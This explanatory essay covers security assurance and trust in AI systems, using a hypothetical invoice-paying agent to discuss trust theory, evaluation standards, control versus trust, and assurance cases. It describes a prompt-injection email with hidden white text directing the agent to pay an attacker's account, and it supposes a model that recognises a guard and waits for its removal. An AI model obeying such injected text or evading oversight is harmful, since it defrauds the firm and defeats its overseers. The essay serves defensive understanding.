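# Security Assurance and Trust in AI Systems

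## What trust and security assurance mean

Security assurance is the evidence that a system's protections exist, work, and will keep working under attack. For an AI system, that evidence has to cover the model as well as the software around it and the company that runs it, because a failure in either of those can also harm the people who depend on the system. Most of those people cannot inspect the system. Anyone who has to decide from the outside whether to depend on it, such as a customer, regulator or insurer, is a relying party.

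For example, a firm might install an AI agent, which is a language model with access to tools that let it act as well as answer. The agent reads the firm's email, picks out the invoices and pays them from the firm's bank account. The firm sets two rules: money may go only to approved suppliers for invoices that a member of staff has confirmed, and confidential mail must stay inside the firm. Security engineers call a set of rules like this a security policy.

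### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* begins by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. The distinction matters because people often trust things that do not deserve it and withhold trust from things that do. In the encyclopedia's account, trusting someone means accepting that they could let you down while relying on them to be competent and willing to do what you need. Trust is also nearly always specific, as in Russell Hardin's formula "A trusts B to do X", which the encyclopedia quotes.

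Trust in AI systems varies in who is trusting, whom or what they trust, and what they trust it to do. An employee who asks an AI agent whether an invoice has gone out, and acts on the reply, is trusting a model's answers. The firm that gave the agent's vendor access to its mailbox is trusting a company with its data. Good evidence for one kind of trust can be irrelevant to the other. For example, a test of how accurately the model reads invoices does not show whether the vendor's staff can browse the firm's mail.

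States also trust a company when they leave it in charge of a dangerous capability, such as a model that is very good at breaking into computers. In the United States, for example, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable ones, in August 2026. The government had not released it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of September, technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves, Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*.

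Reliance is simpler than trust. To rely on something is to plan on its happening, and people rely on many things they wouldn't say they trust. Annette Baier, whose account of trust is still influential, distinguished the two by how we feel when things go wrong. We may be disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, but we feel betrayed only by someone we trusted. By that standard, the firm can rely on its payment agent, and perhaps trust the people who built it, but it cannot trust the agent itself. Other philosophers hold what the encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, on which trusting someone is simply judging that the risk of relying on them is low. Critics reasonably object that these views erase the line between trust and mere reliance.

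The definition of trust used here is closer to the risk-assessment camp's because security work needs a word that covers software and companies as well as friends. Trust is the willingness to depend on a party or system when its failure would cause harm. Trustworthiness means deserving that trust, whether or not anyone gives it. Depending on something without being willing to is mere reliance, as when a bank forces a firm to use the payment agent.

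The definition ignores motives. A vendor that guards the firm's mail only because it fears a lawsuit counts as trustworthy, provided the fear is dependable. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, thinks this is the right way to look at companies. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) separates interpersonal trust, which rests on morals and reputation, from social trust, which is about reliability and predictability among strangers and rests on laws and security technology. A person can ask a friend to carry a package across town or pay the post office to do it, but only the post office can do this on a large scale. Schneier worries that people will confuse the two kinds of trust when they use AI, because a system that chats in a friendly voice encourages them to trust it as a friend while it works for the company that owns it.

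Philosophers also distinguish justified trust from well-grounded trust. Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object is trustworthy. If the firm reads thorough test reports before it installs the agent, and the agent has a flaw that every competent tester would have missed, the firm's trust is justified but not well-grounded. If a rival firm buys a sound agent because it liked the salesman, its trust is well-grounded but not justified. Assurance can justify trust but cannot guarantee that it is well-grounded, although good evidence should make that more likely.

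### Trusted components

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the security policy. The blog post *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (microkerneldude, 2008) describes something closer to the usual sense, in which people call a system trusted when they have given it security-critical or safety-critical work, whether or not it does that work properly. A component is trustworthy if it will not fail at that work. A spy inside an intelligence agency is trusted in this sense because he holds its secrets, but he is not trustworthy.

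The label "trusted" always depends on a policy. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* states, "A trusted system must be trusted for something." We can therefore find the trusted parts of the payment agent by taking each rule in the policy and asking what would have to go wrong for someone to break it.

If the model itself holds the password to the bank account, the rule about payments depends on the model, so the model is trusted. But it has a well-known weakness to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. For example, an attacker could send the firm an ordinary-looking email with a line of white text on a white background, stating that a supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay the new account at once. According to Schneier, this works because the model cannot tell legitimate data from malicious commands.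 Both reach the model as text. The model is a clear example of a component that is trusted but not trustworthy, because the firm relies on it to control payments and strangers can manipulate it by email.

In an alternative design, a small separate program holds the bank password and pays only accounts on the approved list, for invoices that staff have confirmed. The model can propose payments but cannot make them. If an injected email fools the model into proposing a payment to an unknown account, the program refuses it. This is an improvement because the payment rule no longer depends on trusting the model. The trusted parts are now the small program, the approved list, the machine they run on and the staff who confirm invoices. Engineers call the hardware and software among these parts the trusted computing base, and they try to keep it small because every part of it has to be correct.

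The redesign does not help enforce the rule about confidential mail, so the model remains trusted for that rule. It still has to read the mail to do its job, and if it can also send messages, an attacker can try to get it to forward confidential mail.

Attacks on agents like this one are now a standard concern. In November 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put out for comment a draft catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems that concentrates on agents. (Readers who look it up will find "SI", for "super intelligence", where they expect "AI". The change follows the presidential order that Leong covered.)

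### Protections and the evidence that they work

People often confuse a protection with evidence about how well it works. The small program that guards the bank account is a protection, and a report by testers who spent two weeks trying to get a payment past it is evidence about that protection. Vendors have some incentive not to correct this confusion, since a list of security features is easy to produce.

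Grzelak, Olive and Pande (2025) of Google, in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, distinguish security teams, which design, build and operate controls, from assurance teams, which check that those controls enforce the company's security policies as intended, find the gaps and get them fixed. Assurance teams work much like quality inspectors in a factory, who examine both the goods and the process that made them. In the paper, assurance functions include red teaming (attacking one's own system as a real adversary might), vulnerability management, detection and response, and threat intelligence.

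A system can have protection without evidence that it works, or evidence that a measure works even though the measure prevents nothing. The guard program might be flawless but untested, in which case the firm is safe but has no good reason to think so. Or the vendor might have extensive tests showing that the agent records every payment faithfully, although recording a payment doesn't stop it.

Google's definition describes work that a company does on its own systems, but outsiders need to see some of the results. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) includes this step, saying that AI assurance "measures, evaluates and communicates the trustworthiness of AI systems". Measuring means gathering data on how the system behaves, evaluating means judging that data against benchmarks in standards or regulatory guidance, and communicating covers everything from an internal dashboard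 to a public certificate. The definition extends beyond security to bias audits and assessments of a system's effect on society, with secure data and systems as a "key baseline requirement". The guidance also treats shared standards as essential, because "without standards we have advice, not assurance". That seems right for the payment agent, since a consultant's opinion that the agent is "secure" is of little use to the firm's insurer unless the insurer knows what the consultant checked it against.

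The practice of grading such evidence comes from the US military. In 1967 a Defense Science Board task force began studying how to protect classified files on shared computers. This work eventually led to the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), commonly called the Orange Book. The Orange Book separated the security features a system must have from the assurance requirements that let evaluators check whether those features are present and working. The basis for trusting a system had to be documented well enough for someone independent to examine it. Ratings ran from division D (minimal protection) through C and B to A (verified protection). In the lower classes, confidence came mostly from testing, while the top class, A1, required a verified design.

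Two details of the Orange Book are relevant to the payment agent. First, the department warned that a good rating did not authorize a product's use in any particular setting, which needed its own approval. A laboratory can examine an email agent thoroughly without knowing who at the firm can edit the list of approved suppliers. Second, the criteria put particular emphasis on preventing disclosure, but an agent can pay a thief without disclosing anything. That payment is a failure of integrity. Integrity means that data and actions are what they should be, and Schneier expects it to be the main security problem of the coming decade.

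The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book. Government bodies from twelve countries contributed to the 2022 version. A vendor writes a document called a security target, which describes what its product protects and how, and an evaluator checks the product against it. The standard describes the outcome as a "level of confidence" in the product's security functions (quoted in Persson, 2024, *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*).

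Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels of that confidence, called evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, "functionally tested", the evaluator tests the product as customers receive it, without needing the developer's help, and produces evidence that it behaves as its documentation describes. This level suits cases where the threats are not serious. EAL4 is "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", and EAL7 adds formal verification of the design, which uses mathematical methods. Each higher level adds rigour, scope or depth and costs more. The standard describes the scale as a balance between assurance and the cost and feasibility of obtaining it.

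The levels therefore grade how rigorously a product's security claims were checked. Suppose one vendor claims only that its payment agent logs every payment, and has that claim evaluated at EAL4. Another claims that its agent blocks payments to any account not on an approved list, and has that claim evaluated at EAL1. The logging agent has the higher level even though the blocking agent has the stronger protection. A high level does provide some evidence of resistance to attack, because the search for vulnerabilities becomes more demanding towards the top of the scale, but only for the functions in the security target. Whether certified products have fewer vulnerabilities in practice is an empirical question. Despite the debate over levels, a recent proposal for auditing AI companies has its own scale of "AI Assurance Levels".

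### Security among the properties of trustworthy AI

A payment agent that no attacker can touch may still be a bad agent. It might misread invoices, or pay small suppliers late and large ones on time, or leave the accountants unable to work out why it paid anyone. Security is one property among several, and the best-known list of them is in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST released in January 2023. Its chapter on the subject, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

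- validity and reliability: the system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it
- safety: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- security and resilience: it holds up against attacks and unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: people can find out about the system, and someone answers for it
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
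- privacy: it protects personal information
- fairness: its developers and users keep harmful bias in check

NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House asked in July 2025 for the removal of references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A later edition may word the list differently.

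NIST defines a system as secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use, and as resilient if it can withstand unexpected events or degrade gracefully. The typical threats it names are inputs built to fool a model, tampering with training data, and theft of the model itself. NIST also states that the characteristics trade off against one another and that a good score on one does not make up for a bad score on another. Its examples of undesirable systems include those that are "highly secure but unfair".

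Fred Schneider's textbook, *Schneider on Security*, makes a similar point about computers in general, that attacks are one of several things that undermine a system's trustworthiness, alongside failing parts and operator mistakes. Attacks differ from the others because attackers are drawn by money. The rate at which stray particles flip bits in a chip does not rise when the chip starts handling payments, but a thief will put more effort into the next email if the firm lets its agent pay out more. Last year's record of safe operation is therefore weaker evidence about security than about wear and tear.

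NIST includes security on its list but treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. This is reasonable, since a fair and transparent agent is useless if it cannot read an invoice. Schneier argues that trustworthy AI also requires security, because accuracy is worthless if users cannot rule out that someone has hacked the system. The two positions are compatible, because accuracy matters but can be measured under conditions that an attacker changes. The vendor may have measured the agent at 99% accuracy on honest invoices, and the firm should care about that number, but it applies only as long as nobody else is giving the agent instructions.

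## Whether control creates trust or replaces it

The small program that guards the firm's bank account is a control, meaning it restricts what the payment agent can do. A security engineer would probably say that it gives the firm a reason to trust the agent. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum would say that the firm no longer has to trust the agent with payments. This disagreement is only partly about the word "trust". Restricting and watching people may change how they behave, as well as what others conclude when they behave well.

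### Nissenbaum's argument

Nissenbaum argued in *Can Trust be Secured Online?* (1999), and more fully in *Securing Trust Online* (2001), that security tools would not produce trust online even if engineers perfected them. At the time, online sellers worried that fear of fraud would keep customers away. People on the web could not see whom they were dealing with, and they lacked the usual cues for trusting a stranger, such as a shared history or a familiar role like shopkeeper or pilot. Security experts proposed to make up for this with passwords and firewalls to keep intruders out, digital signatures to prove who people were, and monitoring to catch wrongdoers.

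Nissenbaum takes trust to be what Annette Baier calls "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". You trust someone when you accept that they could hurt you but believe that they mean no harm. A guarantee that they cannot hurt you removes the vulnerability and leaves you with safety, which Nissenbaum distinguishes from trust. Someone sitting near a shackled, violent psychopath may feel safe without trusting him.

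Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, called trust "merely an imperfect substitute for information". On that view, nothing is lost when control replaces trust, and anyone who can have certainty should take it. Nissenbaum answers that making an online space completely safe rules out much of what made it worth entering, because its operators have to decide in advance who may enter and what they may do there, and then watch them. The payment agent has the same problem on a small scale. A program that pays only approved suppliers is safe partly because it cannot pay anyone new, even a plumber needed urgently to fix a burst pipe.

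Nissenbaum also claims that trust grows only when one party has a real chance to betray the other and doesn't take it, an idea that comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. On this view, trust in a party under complete control can't grow, because that party never has the chance to betray anyone. A study by Kollock, described in Cheshire and Cook (2004), offers some experimental support. People traded goods, and some knew the goods' true value as they bargained. Others learned it only after the negotiations had ended, which gave sellers a chance to lie. Where sellers could lie, traders more often stayed with partners who had proved honest, even though untested partners might have offered better deals.

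Finally, Nissenbaum argues that control can make people behave worse. She quotes Roderick Kramer's review of research on organisations, which reported that people may lose some of their motivation to behave well once they think outside pressures govern what they do. Surveillance can then encourage the conduct that managers wanted to stop.

Nissenbaum's argument covers trust in people, organisations and other parties with intentions. It sets aside trust in computer systems, for which Nissenbaum prefers the word "confidence", so it applies to the payment agent's vendor and the vendor's staff, but only doubtfully to the agent. Nissenbaum also welcomes tight security for sites such as banks, military compounds and nuclear power plants, and recommends pockets of high security with minimal safety nets everywhere else. A program with access to a company's bank account seems to belong in a high-security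 pocket.

### What a control adds to trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, agree that control is at odds with trust in the strict sense of trust in another agent's own willingness and competence. But strict trust is only one part of what people need before they will rely on someone, and control can supply what is missing. A firm with moderate faith in a new bookkeeper may still hand over the accounts if a second person has to sign the cheques. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that control sometimes increases even strict trust, because it can make the other party more willing or more effective. For example, a bookkeeper who knows that a colleague will check the figures may take more care.

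If trust is the willingness to depend on something whose failure would cause harm, Castelfranchi and Falcone are right about the payment agent. A firm that would never give the model its bank password might be willing to let it propose payments to a program that can refuse them. Adding the program reduces what the firm entrusts to the model itself but increases what it entrusts to the whole arrangement.

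Control also gives people new things to trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone include the control itself, its operator, and the authorities who are supposed to step in. For the firm, these are the guard program, the employee who can edit the list of approved suppliers, and perhaps the police.

Singer and Bishop (2020), in *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful*, reach a similar conclusion, though they view trust much less favorably. By their definition, Anna trusts Bill if she relies on him and cannot, or chooses not to, monitor or control whether he meets her expectations, even if she dislikes him or has no choice. They argue that "trust relationships are the root of vulnerabilities". One of their examples is Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. One computer could send another a short piece of text, state its length, and ask for the text back. The receiving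 computer relied on the stated length without checking it. An attacker could therefore send a few letters, claim to have sent far more, and receive other data from the computer's memory, including private encryption keys.

Singer and Bishop think the usual methods of risk analysis overlook such relationships because they focus on known flaws and the controls that fix them. They would have an engineer first list everything the system relies on without checking, then add controls to shorten the list, and treat what remains as accepted risk. For the payment agent, the list would include the guard program and the vendor's power to replace the model overnight, which no scan for software flaws would find.

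Singer and Bishop acknowledge that a control seldom eliminates reliance. Computers used to accept connections based on network addresses, which attackers could forge. Cryptography made forgery harder, but in their account it only shifted the reliance to cryptographic keys and the people who managed them. They also retell Ken Thompson's attack on a compiler, the program that translates human-written code into code that a machine can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that it inserted a secret password into the login program, then altered it again so that it inserted the same trick into new copies of itself. He then restored the original source code, so programmers who read the source of the compiler or the login program would have found nothing wrong.

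This weakens Nissenbaum's argument from definition, which holds only if the control amounts to a guarantee, and few real controls do. The person sitting near the shackled psychopath may have no trust in the psychopath, but still places a good deal of trust in whoever made the shackles and whoever has the key.

Nissenbaum agrees with Singer and Bishop that trusting means being vulnerable, but they differ over whether that vulnerability is worth having. It often is between friends or in a lively online community, but a firm seems to gain nothing from being vulnerable to its invoice software.

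Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish two kinds of control by purpose. Influencing control aims to prevent violations and mistakes, as when a contract sets a penalty for a vendor that reads the firm's mail. Safety control, which they also call correction or adjustment control, aims to prevent damage after a violation or mistake has happened. The guard program is a safety control on the model, because it blocks a payment to a thief after the model has already followed the instructions in the thief's email. Telling the model to ignore payment requests from strangers would be an attempt at influencing control, but a weak one, since the thief is sending instructions too.

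### Experiments on contracts and control

In *Online Trust, Trustworthiness, or Assurance?*, Cheshire (2011) draws on experiments with people interacting through computers and finds both promise and danger in replacing trust between people with "assurance structures". Assurance here means an arrangement that secures good behaviour, not evidence about it. Cheshire argues that the internet's future depends on whether its builders use such structures to limit ambiguity or let trust emerge while some risk remains.

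*Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a 2002 experiment in which Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested the danger that control replaces trust. One player received $8 and could either keep it, ending the game, or give it to a second player, tripling it to $24. The second player could then split the money evenly or keep $20 and return $4. Some first players heard that the second player had chosen a binding contract, but after two of the four rounds they heard that the second player had rejected it. Others played all four rounds without a contract.

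Under the contract, first players handed over the money every time. After the contract was removed, they did so only about 40% of the time. Players who never had a contract began at about 86%, and their rate did not drop in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan argue that the contract caused this difference by keeping players from reading cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness. This fits Luhmann's idea of a test, because a partner who shares the money under a binding contract has not shown whether they would share it without one.

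The experiment has a weakness, though. A first player who hands over the money ends up with $12 if the partner is fair and $4 if not, while keeping it guarantees $8. Someone who cares only about average winnings should therefore hand it over whenever the chance of a fair partner is better than one half. The players in the contract group had just learned that their partner had turned down a contract, and they might well have wondered why. Some of the fall to 40% could reflect that suspicion rather than the contract's effect on trust in the earlier rounds. The contract also worked while it was in place, when the rate was 100%, compared with 86% without it.

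Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied how people respond to being controlled. In their game, an agent chose how much costly effort to make for a principal, who could either impose a minimum or leave the choice free. On average, agents made less effort when the principal imposed a minimum, which Falk and Kosfeld attribute to the agents feeling mistrusted. Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum often did not reduce effort when the two sides had an informal agreement and had chosen the minimum together. In later work, a minimum reduced effort even with informal agreements, but not when it bound both parties. The drop in effort therefore seems to come less from the restriction itself than from one side imposing it on the other.

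The effect on trust depends on the kind of enforcement. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* reports a web-based experiment that simulated an online market. Reputation systems, which publish how traders have behaved, could reinforce people's general trust and trustworthiness, but contracts did not. In a separate survey experiment, people who recalled their own eBay feedback scores became more trusting and trustworthy. A likely reason is that reputation systems leave traders free to cheat, so their trustworthiness is still tested.

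Other research suggests that contracts can support trust. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) concede that a perfectly enforceable contract leaves no role for trust, but they found that trust and enforcement can help each other when contracts are imperfect. In a laboratory experiment that varied the two separately, more trust did not increase the gains from trade when enforcement was poor, but increased them greatly when enforcement was better. Their explanation is that the same rules can support either cooperative or uncooperative behaviour, and people's initial beliefs about each other decide which one they settle into. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* reports Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger's evidence from firms. Evidence from firms is closer to real life than a game played for $8, but it is hard to tell from it whether trust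 or the contract came first, since companies that already trust each other may find it easier to agree on a contract.

### From people to companies and models

Falk and Kosfeld's result could carry over to the staff of an AI company, which has good reason to restrict who can copy its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. If the company does this by treating every engineer as a suspect, it may lose some of the goodwill that leads engineers to report a strange login or admit to a mistake. The size of the effect is unknown, because engineers who know that spies want the weights may see the point of the rules in a way that players of a laboratory game did not. But the experiments suggest the simple precaution of applying the rules to executives too.

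Malhotra and Murnighan's result bears on how outsiders judge the company. A company that runs legally required safety tests shows that it obeys the law, but shows little about what it would do if the law lapsed. Keeping a voluntary promise reveals more about the company, which is roughly why Malhotra and Murnighan recommend non-binding agreements. If an AI company has a dangerous model, however, testing its character this way could be very risky, because a regulator would discover a broken promise only after the harm was done.

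Very little of the psychology clearly applies to a language model. Experiments on people give no reason to think that a guard program hurts a model's feelings or reduces its motivation to pay invoices honestly. A model might behave differently when its instructions mention monitoring, but a developer would have to test the model itself to find out.

The problem of inference does carry over, because it concerns the observer's reasoning, not the controlled party's feelings. Suppose the payment agent runs for a year and no money goes astray. That record reflects the model and the guard program together. Strangers could have fooled the model every week while the guard blocked the resulting payments. The firm might want to remove the guard because it is slow and annoys the accountants, but the record doesn't show whether the model would be safe without it.

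The payment agent has an advantage here over the players in the contract game. Because the guard program acts after the model has chosen, it can log every payment it refuses. The firm can read the log and learn how often the model was tricked, without losing any money. This answers much of Nissenbaum's point about tests, since a safety control can let the model fail a test while preventing the damage. Logging refusals would work less well on a dishonest bookkeeper, who knows about the second signature and may wait until the firm drops it. The same doubt would apply to a model that could recognise the guard and wait for its removal.

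### Who holds the control

Schneier's distinction between interpersonal and social trust explains why the dispute looks different for friends and for companies. Friends can rely on morals and reputation, but strangers need laws and security technologies, which compel good behaviour. Schneier's example is taxi driving, which used to be among the most dangerous jobs in the country. Schneier thinks Uber changed that by putting driver and passenger under constant surveillance and having each rate the other.

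Nissenbaum might say that the passenger has safety rather than trust, but the passenger still gets into a stranger's car, and for most purposes that is what matters. The example blurs Schneier's own grouping, because star ratings are a form of reputation that only technology makes possible at this scale. Along with Kuwabara's result, it suggests that reputation can support trust among strangers if somebody keeps the records honestly.

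Nissenbaum also objects that security guards against the wrong people. Security experts concentrate on outsiders such as hackers and thieves, but insiders, who have permission to be there, can do as much damage to trust. Nissenbaum's main examples are respectable companies that track people around the web and use their data without asking. As a comparison, Nissenbaum cites US figures showing that strangers committed 22% of murders in which the relationship between killer and victim was known.

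Schneier has the same worry about AI. An assistant may be a "double agent", recommending a hotel because the hotel paid the company that runs the assistant. Perfect security against hackers would not prevent this, and might help the company by keeping competitors and researchers out. Schneier does not expect the market to fix the problem, and wants governments to regulate the people and companies behind AI systems, with penalties large enough to change their behaviour. In 2001, Nissenbaum proposed a broader remedy that included addressing the imbalance of power between individuals and the organisations that build online services.

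A dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how far two parties can differ over the same control. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

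*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The argument has some force because, in Singer and Bishop's terms, an army that uses a model its vendor can alter is trusting the vendor, whether it wants to or not. The firm with the payment agent is in the same position, since its vendor could change the model at any time, for good reasons or bad, and the firm might not notice.

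But the argument seems to apply too broadly. Any vendor that can update its model has this kind of influence, including vendors that never ask what the customer plans to do, so influence alone cannot explain why one company is a risk and its competitors are not. The obvious difference is that Anthropic asked for limits. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

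Someone worried about autonomous weapons would see a vendor's power to set limits on its model as a protection, while a commander who needs the model to work during a war would see it as a way for the system to fail. Both are relying parties in the sense that they would suffer if the wrong people had that control, but they disagree about who the wrong people are. Technical checks might let the Pentagon confirm that nobody had changed a model since testing, but they would not settle whether a company may refuse to have its model used for surveillance.

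## How security evidence justifies trust

Suppose the firm receives a report that its payment agent passed a security audit. The report describes what the auditors did and saw last month, but the firm wants to know whether the agent will resist thieves next month. The firm needs an argument to connect the two, and that argument can fail even if the auditors did their work well.

### Assurance cases

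Engineers write such arguments down as assurance cases, or safety cases when the subject is safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is data that supports a claim, and arguments connect evidence to claims, or smaller claims to larger ones. Arguments rest on assumptions, which the case should state so others can challenge them. A good case also records defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of it.

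A case for the firm's payment rule might begin with this claim: for the next six months, a thief who can only send the firm email cannot get the agent to pay the thief's account. The words "who can only send the firm email" are the threat model, a statement of which attackers, with which means, the protection has to withstand. A thief who bribes an accountant is outside it. Three smaller claims support the main one:

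- The bank takes payment orders only from the guard program. The evidence is the bank's list of everyone and everything with access to the account.
- The guard program pays only accounts on the approved list, for invoices that staff have confirmed. The evidence is a review of its code and a log of test payments that it refused.
- Every account on the approved list belongs to a real supplier. The evidence is a record of the phone calls in which staff checked each supplier's bank details.

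The case also assumes that nobody has taken over the computer that runs the guard program, or the login of an employee who can edit the list.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim directly, as when a tester sends the firm an email and gets paid. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example by showing that the test payments went through an older version of the guard program. An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence valid but shows that it doesn't establish the claim. For example, staff may have called every supplier, but used the phone number in the email that requested the change of bank account, so the call records are genuine but show only that someone answered, not that it was the supplier.

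People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may not look hard for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that they deliberately search for defeaters and write counter-cases against their own claims. Bloomfield and Rushby thought assurance cases had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems, but had seen them struggle with machine learning and security.

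The firm's other rule, that confidential mail stays inside, shows why. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives a general reason to doubt that the model will spot malicious instructions and ignore them, which is the obvious argument that the rule will hold. An agent judges a request partly by its context, such as who sent it and what company policy allows, and an attacker can forge that context. Without some way to check, the agent cannot tell whether a message from the finance director is real or forged. The paper accepts that outside checks, such as cryptographic proof of the sender's identity or a question to the user, could settle some of these cases, so how far its argument applies depends on which checks a particular agent has.

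The firm could instead base the mail case on a restriction. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that a simple rule stops a defined class of attacks. Under this rule, once the agent reads untrusted material, it permanently loses every tool an attacker could misuse. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result. Proof is about the strongest evidence an assurance case can contain, but it still depends on assumptions. This one assumes, among other things, that the model does not decide when to obey by looking at a secret. The rule would also be awkward for the payment agent, which reads strangers' email all day and would lose the ability to send mail after reading the first message.

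An argument that needs many claims to be true can be weak even when each claim is likely. If the firm is 95% sure of each of its three smaller claims, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only about 86% sure that all three are true. Barrett and colleagues worked through a seven-part fragment of a case about whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and they needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. They expect that level of confidence to be very hard to reach when a part depends on judgments about the future, though several different arguments for the same claim might help.

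Many practitioners doubt that such numbers mean much. Barrett and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. Some people count defeaters instead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method in which a case with five of its six defeaters resolved scores 5|6. But the score doesn't show how much each defeater matters. If the unresolved one is that staff call the number in the thief's email, resolving the other five does little to justify trust.

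### From a passed audit to a degree of belief

Numbers are still useful for showing how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In this example, the agent's controls are sound if they enforce the firm's policy against the attackers in its threat model. Before seeing any audit, the firm thinks there is a 60% chance that the controls are sound, which is its prior. It then learns that the agent passed an audit that 95% of sound systems pass, but so do 40% of unsound ones.

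Imagine 100 vendors like this one, 60 with sound controls and 40 without. The audit passes 57 of the sound vendors and 16 of the unsound ones. Of the 73 that pass, 57 are sound, so the firm should now be about 78% confident. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula, in which P(sound | pass) means the probability that the controls are sound given that they passed:

P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(pass | sound) × P(sound) + P(pass | unsound) × P(unsound)]

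= 0.95 × 0.60 ÷ [0.95 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40] ≈ 0.78

A stricter audit might also pass 95% of sound systems but only 10% of unsound ones. It passes 57 sound vendors and 4 unsound ones, which raises the firm's confidence to about 93%. Both audits pass sound systems equally often, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from how often they pass unsound ones. Statisticians summarise this with the likelihood ratio, the pass rate for sound systems divided by the pass rate for unsound ones. It is about 2.4 for the lenient audit and 9.5 for the strict one.

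To measure how often an audit passes unsound systems, someone has to give the auditors systems with known flaws and count how many they pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a similar check for tests of AI models and reports that almost no laboratory publishes the result. Without that result, a reader has to guess whether a pass justifies 78% or 93% confidence that a system is sound.

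Automated checkers have the same problem. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety rules). Most of these reported successes were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Such checkers catch roughly 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of attacks work, only about one in seven reported successes is real.

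The vendor can also choose what the firm sees. If a vendor can hire up to three lenient auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and show the firm only a passing result, nearly every sound vendor will have a pass to show. So will 78% of unsound vendors, because the chance that all three auditors fail an unsound vendor is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. A pass now raises the firm's confidence from 60% to only 66%, although the certificate looks the same as before.

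| What the firm sees | Sound vendors who could show it (of 60) | Unsound vendors who could show it (of 40) | Chance that the controls are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass from one lenient audit | 57 | 16 | 78% |
| A pass from one strict audit | 57 | 4 | 93% |
| A pass picked from up to three lenient audits | 60 | 31 | 66% |
| Passes from all three lenient audits | 51 | 3 | 95% |

A vendor that fails the lenient audit has only an 11% chance of being sound, so a vendor that hides its failures is withholding results that are more informative than its passes. The firm should therefore ask how many audits the vendor commissioned, as well as how the latest one went.

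The 95% in the table holds only if the three auditors make their mistakes independently. Auditors who all run the same tests will tend to miss the same flaws. Barrett and colleagues explain that a second piece of evidence adds most when, given what is already known, it would be surprising if the claim were false. Mixing kinds of evidence therefore helps. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds that AI safety cases use, including tests, comparisons with other systems, records from real use, and studies of the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.

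The conclusion also depends on the prior. An insurer who has seen many bad payment agents might start at 30%, and would reach only 80% after the strict audit. The firm and the insurer can therefore reason correctly from the same report and still disagree.

### How much confidence is enough

Whether 93% is enough depends on what the firm stands to lose. Let B be the benefit of relying on the agent if its controls are sound, L the loss if they are not, and p the probability that they are sound. Relying on the agent gains B with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p. On average it pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

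p > L ÷ (L + B)

If the agent would save the firm $10,000 in clerical work, and unsound controls would cost it $190,000, then L is 19 times B and the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. Neither audit is enough to reach that threshold. The strict one comes close, at 93%, but the firm would still lose about $3,000 on average by relying on the agent.

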